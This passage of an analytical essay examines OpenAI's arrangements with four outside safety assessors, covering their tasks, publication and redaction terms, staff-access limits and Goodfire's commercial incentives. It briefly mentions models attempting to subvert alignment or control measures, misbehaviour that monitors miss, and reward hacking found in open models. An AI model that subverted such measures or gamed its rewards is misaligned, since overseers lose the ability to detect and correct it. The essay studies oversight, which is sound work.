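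The comparison with Apollo makes this description plausible. Apollo will assess four claims about *subversion*, a model's attempts to undermine alignment or control measures. The claims are that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo could find any of these claims false and report that, whereas debugging succeeds when the fault is gone.

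METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including any that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. It has also tentatively agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors. Like Goodfire, METR may find problems that OpenAI can fix, but its task is to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

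Goodfire's task also goes beyond monitoring models in use, which McGrath had described as almost certainly harmless. If OpenAI keeps rerunning the tools to check its repairs, it risks leaking the test into the training, which Amodei warned about. Information would leak much more slowly than if OpenAI trained directly on a probe. If the researchers only decide whether to keep or discard a version, each decision passes on at most one bit of information about the test, whereas reinforcement learning can use scores from thousands of attempts.

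### Terms for publishing

All four assessors can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays. The published terms differ between assessors.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affected its conclusions.

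Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Transluce accepted a stricter limit on what it can publish from its upcoming study of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it will publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

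The restriction on internal models could exclude the most important results. The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. It adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

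In its description of Goodfire's role, OpenAI is less specific about publication, saying that Goodfire will publish "learnings and findings" as the collaboration progresses. Goodfire could do that with either a frank account of a dangerous model or a technical post about how well its platform handled a large training run.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly allow this because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay is less clearly justified for a finding about a model's goals, because the fix may be superficial, as much unlearning is, and readers who learn of the problem only afterwards may be too easily reassured.

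Critics think the whole programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone with a complaint.

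OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like", but acknowledges that the assessors are still getting information that outsiders have generally not had.

### A supplier's incentives

If OpenAI pays Goodfire, or might later become a larger customer, Goodfire has reason to concentrate on faults that OpenAI can fix. A successful repair shows that its tools work and may lead to more business. Goodfire has less reason to publish findings about a dangerous tendency that nobody knows how to remove, because it would have no repair to sell and the findings could delay a release and embarrass OpenAI.

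This incentive affects what Goodfire tells the public much more than what it tells OpenAI. After the summer's breaches, OpenAI's researchers presumably want to hear alarming news early, and a supplier that kept it from them would look useless after the next incident. But people outside OpenAI also need to know whether its models are safe, and they are not Goodfire's main audience.

Over several years, the same incentive could also affect research. If repairs bring in contracts and searches for unknown dangers do not, Goodfire will probably spend more on repair tools, even if no researcher hides anything. This is the most plausible way for commercial demand to draw methods away from safety needs, but a single collaboration that began last month can't show whether it is happening.

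Goodfire has published bad news about models. It found frequent reward hacking in three leading open models and traced lost safeguards in Ai2's Olmo models to their training data. But there is no sign that the makers of the first three models were Goodfire's customers, and Ai2 promoted the Olmo study as a demonstration of what its openness makes possible. Neither case shows what Goodfire would do if a paying customer wanted to keep an embarrassing result private.

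The other assessors also depend on OpenAI to some extent, since it controls their access and could decline to invite them back. Apollo also advertises its own product, Watcher, on the page that announces its pilot. Goodfire's position is unusual mainly because OpenAI has tried to buy it and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's chief competitors, has invested in it. Anthropic might benefit from bad news about OpenAI's models, but such news would probably complicate a future sale of Goodfire to OpenAI.

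### What the money and access can buy

There is still a good case for the arrangement. Outsiders normally can't read a closed model's activations. Goodfire is the only one of the four assessors whose stated task centres on internals. It will be able to examine models during training, a stage that Apollo says earlier outside tests missed. Goodfire also has experience at a relevant scale. In February it published work on collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters.

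Customers such as Rakuten and Prima Mente give Goodfire a reason to build this infrastructure, and investors have supplied $200 million in two rounds. If safety researchers can later use it to look for hidden goals, they will have a tool that charities and other safety funders might have struggled to pay for on their own.

Organizations can also gain access without commercial work. Transluce will be able to read raw chains of thought and study at least one internal model without taking payment. Commercial work therefore seems more important for building expensive tools than for gaining access to OpenAI's models, unless developers are more willing to share internals with a supplier than with an independent critic.

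Goodfire could be very helpful to OpenAI's researchers even if the public can't rely on it for warnings. In that case, it would be sensible for OpenAI to keep using Goodfire internally and rely on someone else for public assurance. OpenAI's choice of four assessors with different tasks partly achieves this, as long as OpenAI doesn't present Goodfire's debugging as an independent verdict on safety.

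### How to tell whether bad news is missing

Counting Goodfire's published findings would not reveal whether it had withheld any. Suppose a supplier carries out 100 assessments and finds something alarming in 20. It publishes 90% of its reassuring results but only 30% of its alarming ones. Readers then see 72 reassuring reports and six alarming ones, so about 8% of results appear alarming instead of 20%. Of the 22 unpublished results, 14 are alarming. An unpublished result is therefore more likely to be alarming than reassuring, but readers can draw that inference only if they know the assessment took place.

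It would help if OpenAI and Goodfire kept a public register where they listed each assessment when it began, set a date for publication, and later stated what OpenAI had redacted. Goodfire could also disclose whether OpenAI pays it, whether further work depends on the results, and which requests for access OpenAI refused. If a finding would help attackers, a dated and unredacted copy could go to the board's safety committee, as Transluce's will.

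METR's work may provide another check. If METR reports serious misbehaviour in a training run that Goodfire also monitored, people can ask whether Goodfire found it and when it told OpenAI. If Goodfire published nothing about the misbehaviour, its tools might have missed it, or the company might have chosen not to publish. Dated internal reports would show which happened.

It would suggest that revenue helps safety if independent auditors used tools that Goodfire had built for customers and found problems that simpler methods had missed. So would Goodfire continuing to fund searches that no customer had requested, even in a year of poor sales. The most persuasive evidence of its independence would be a Goodfire report on a serious fault in an OpenAI model that OpenAI did not yet know how to fix.
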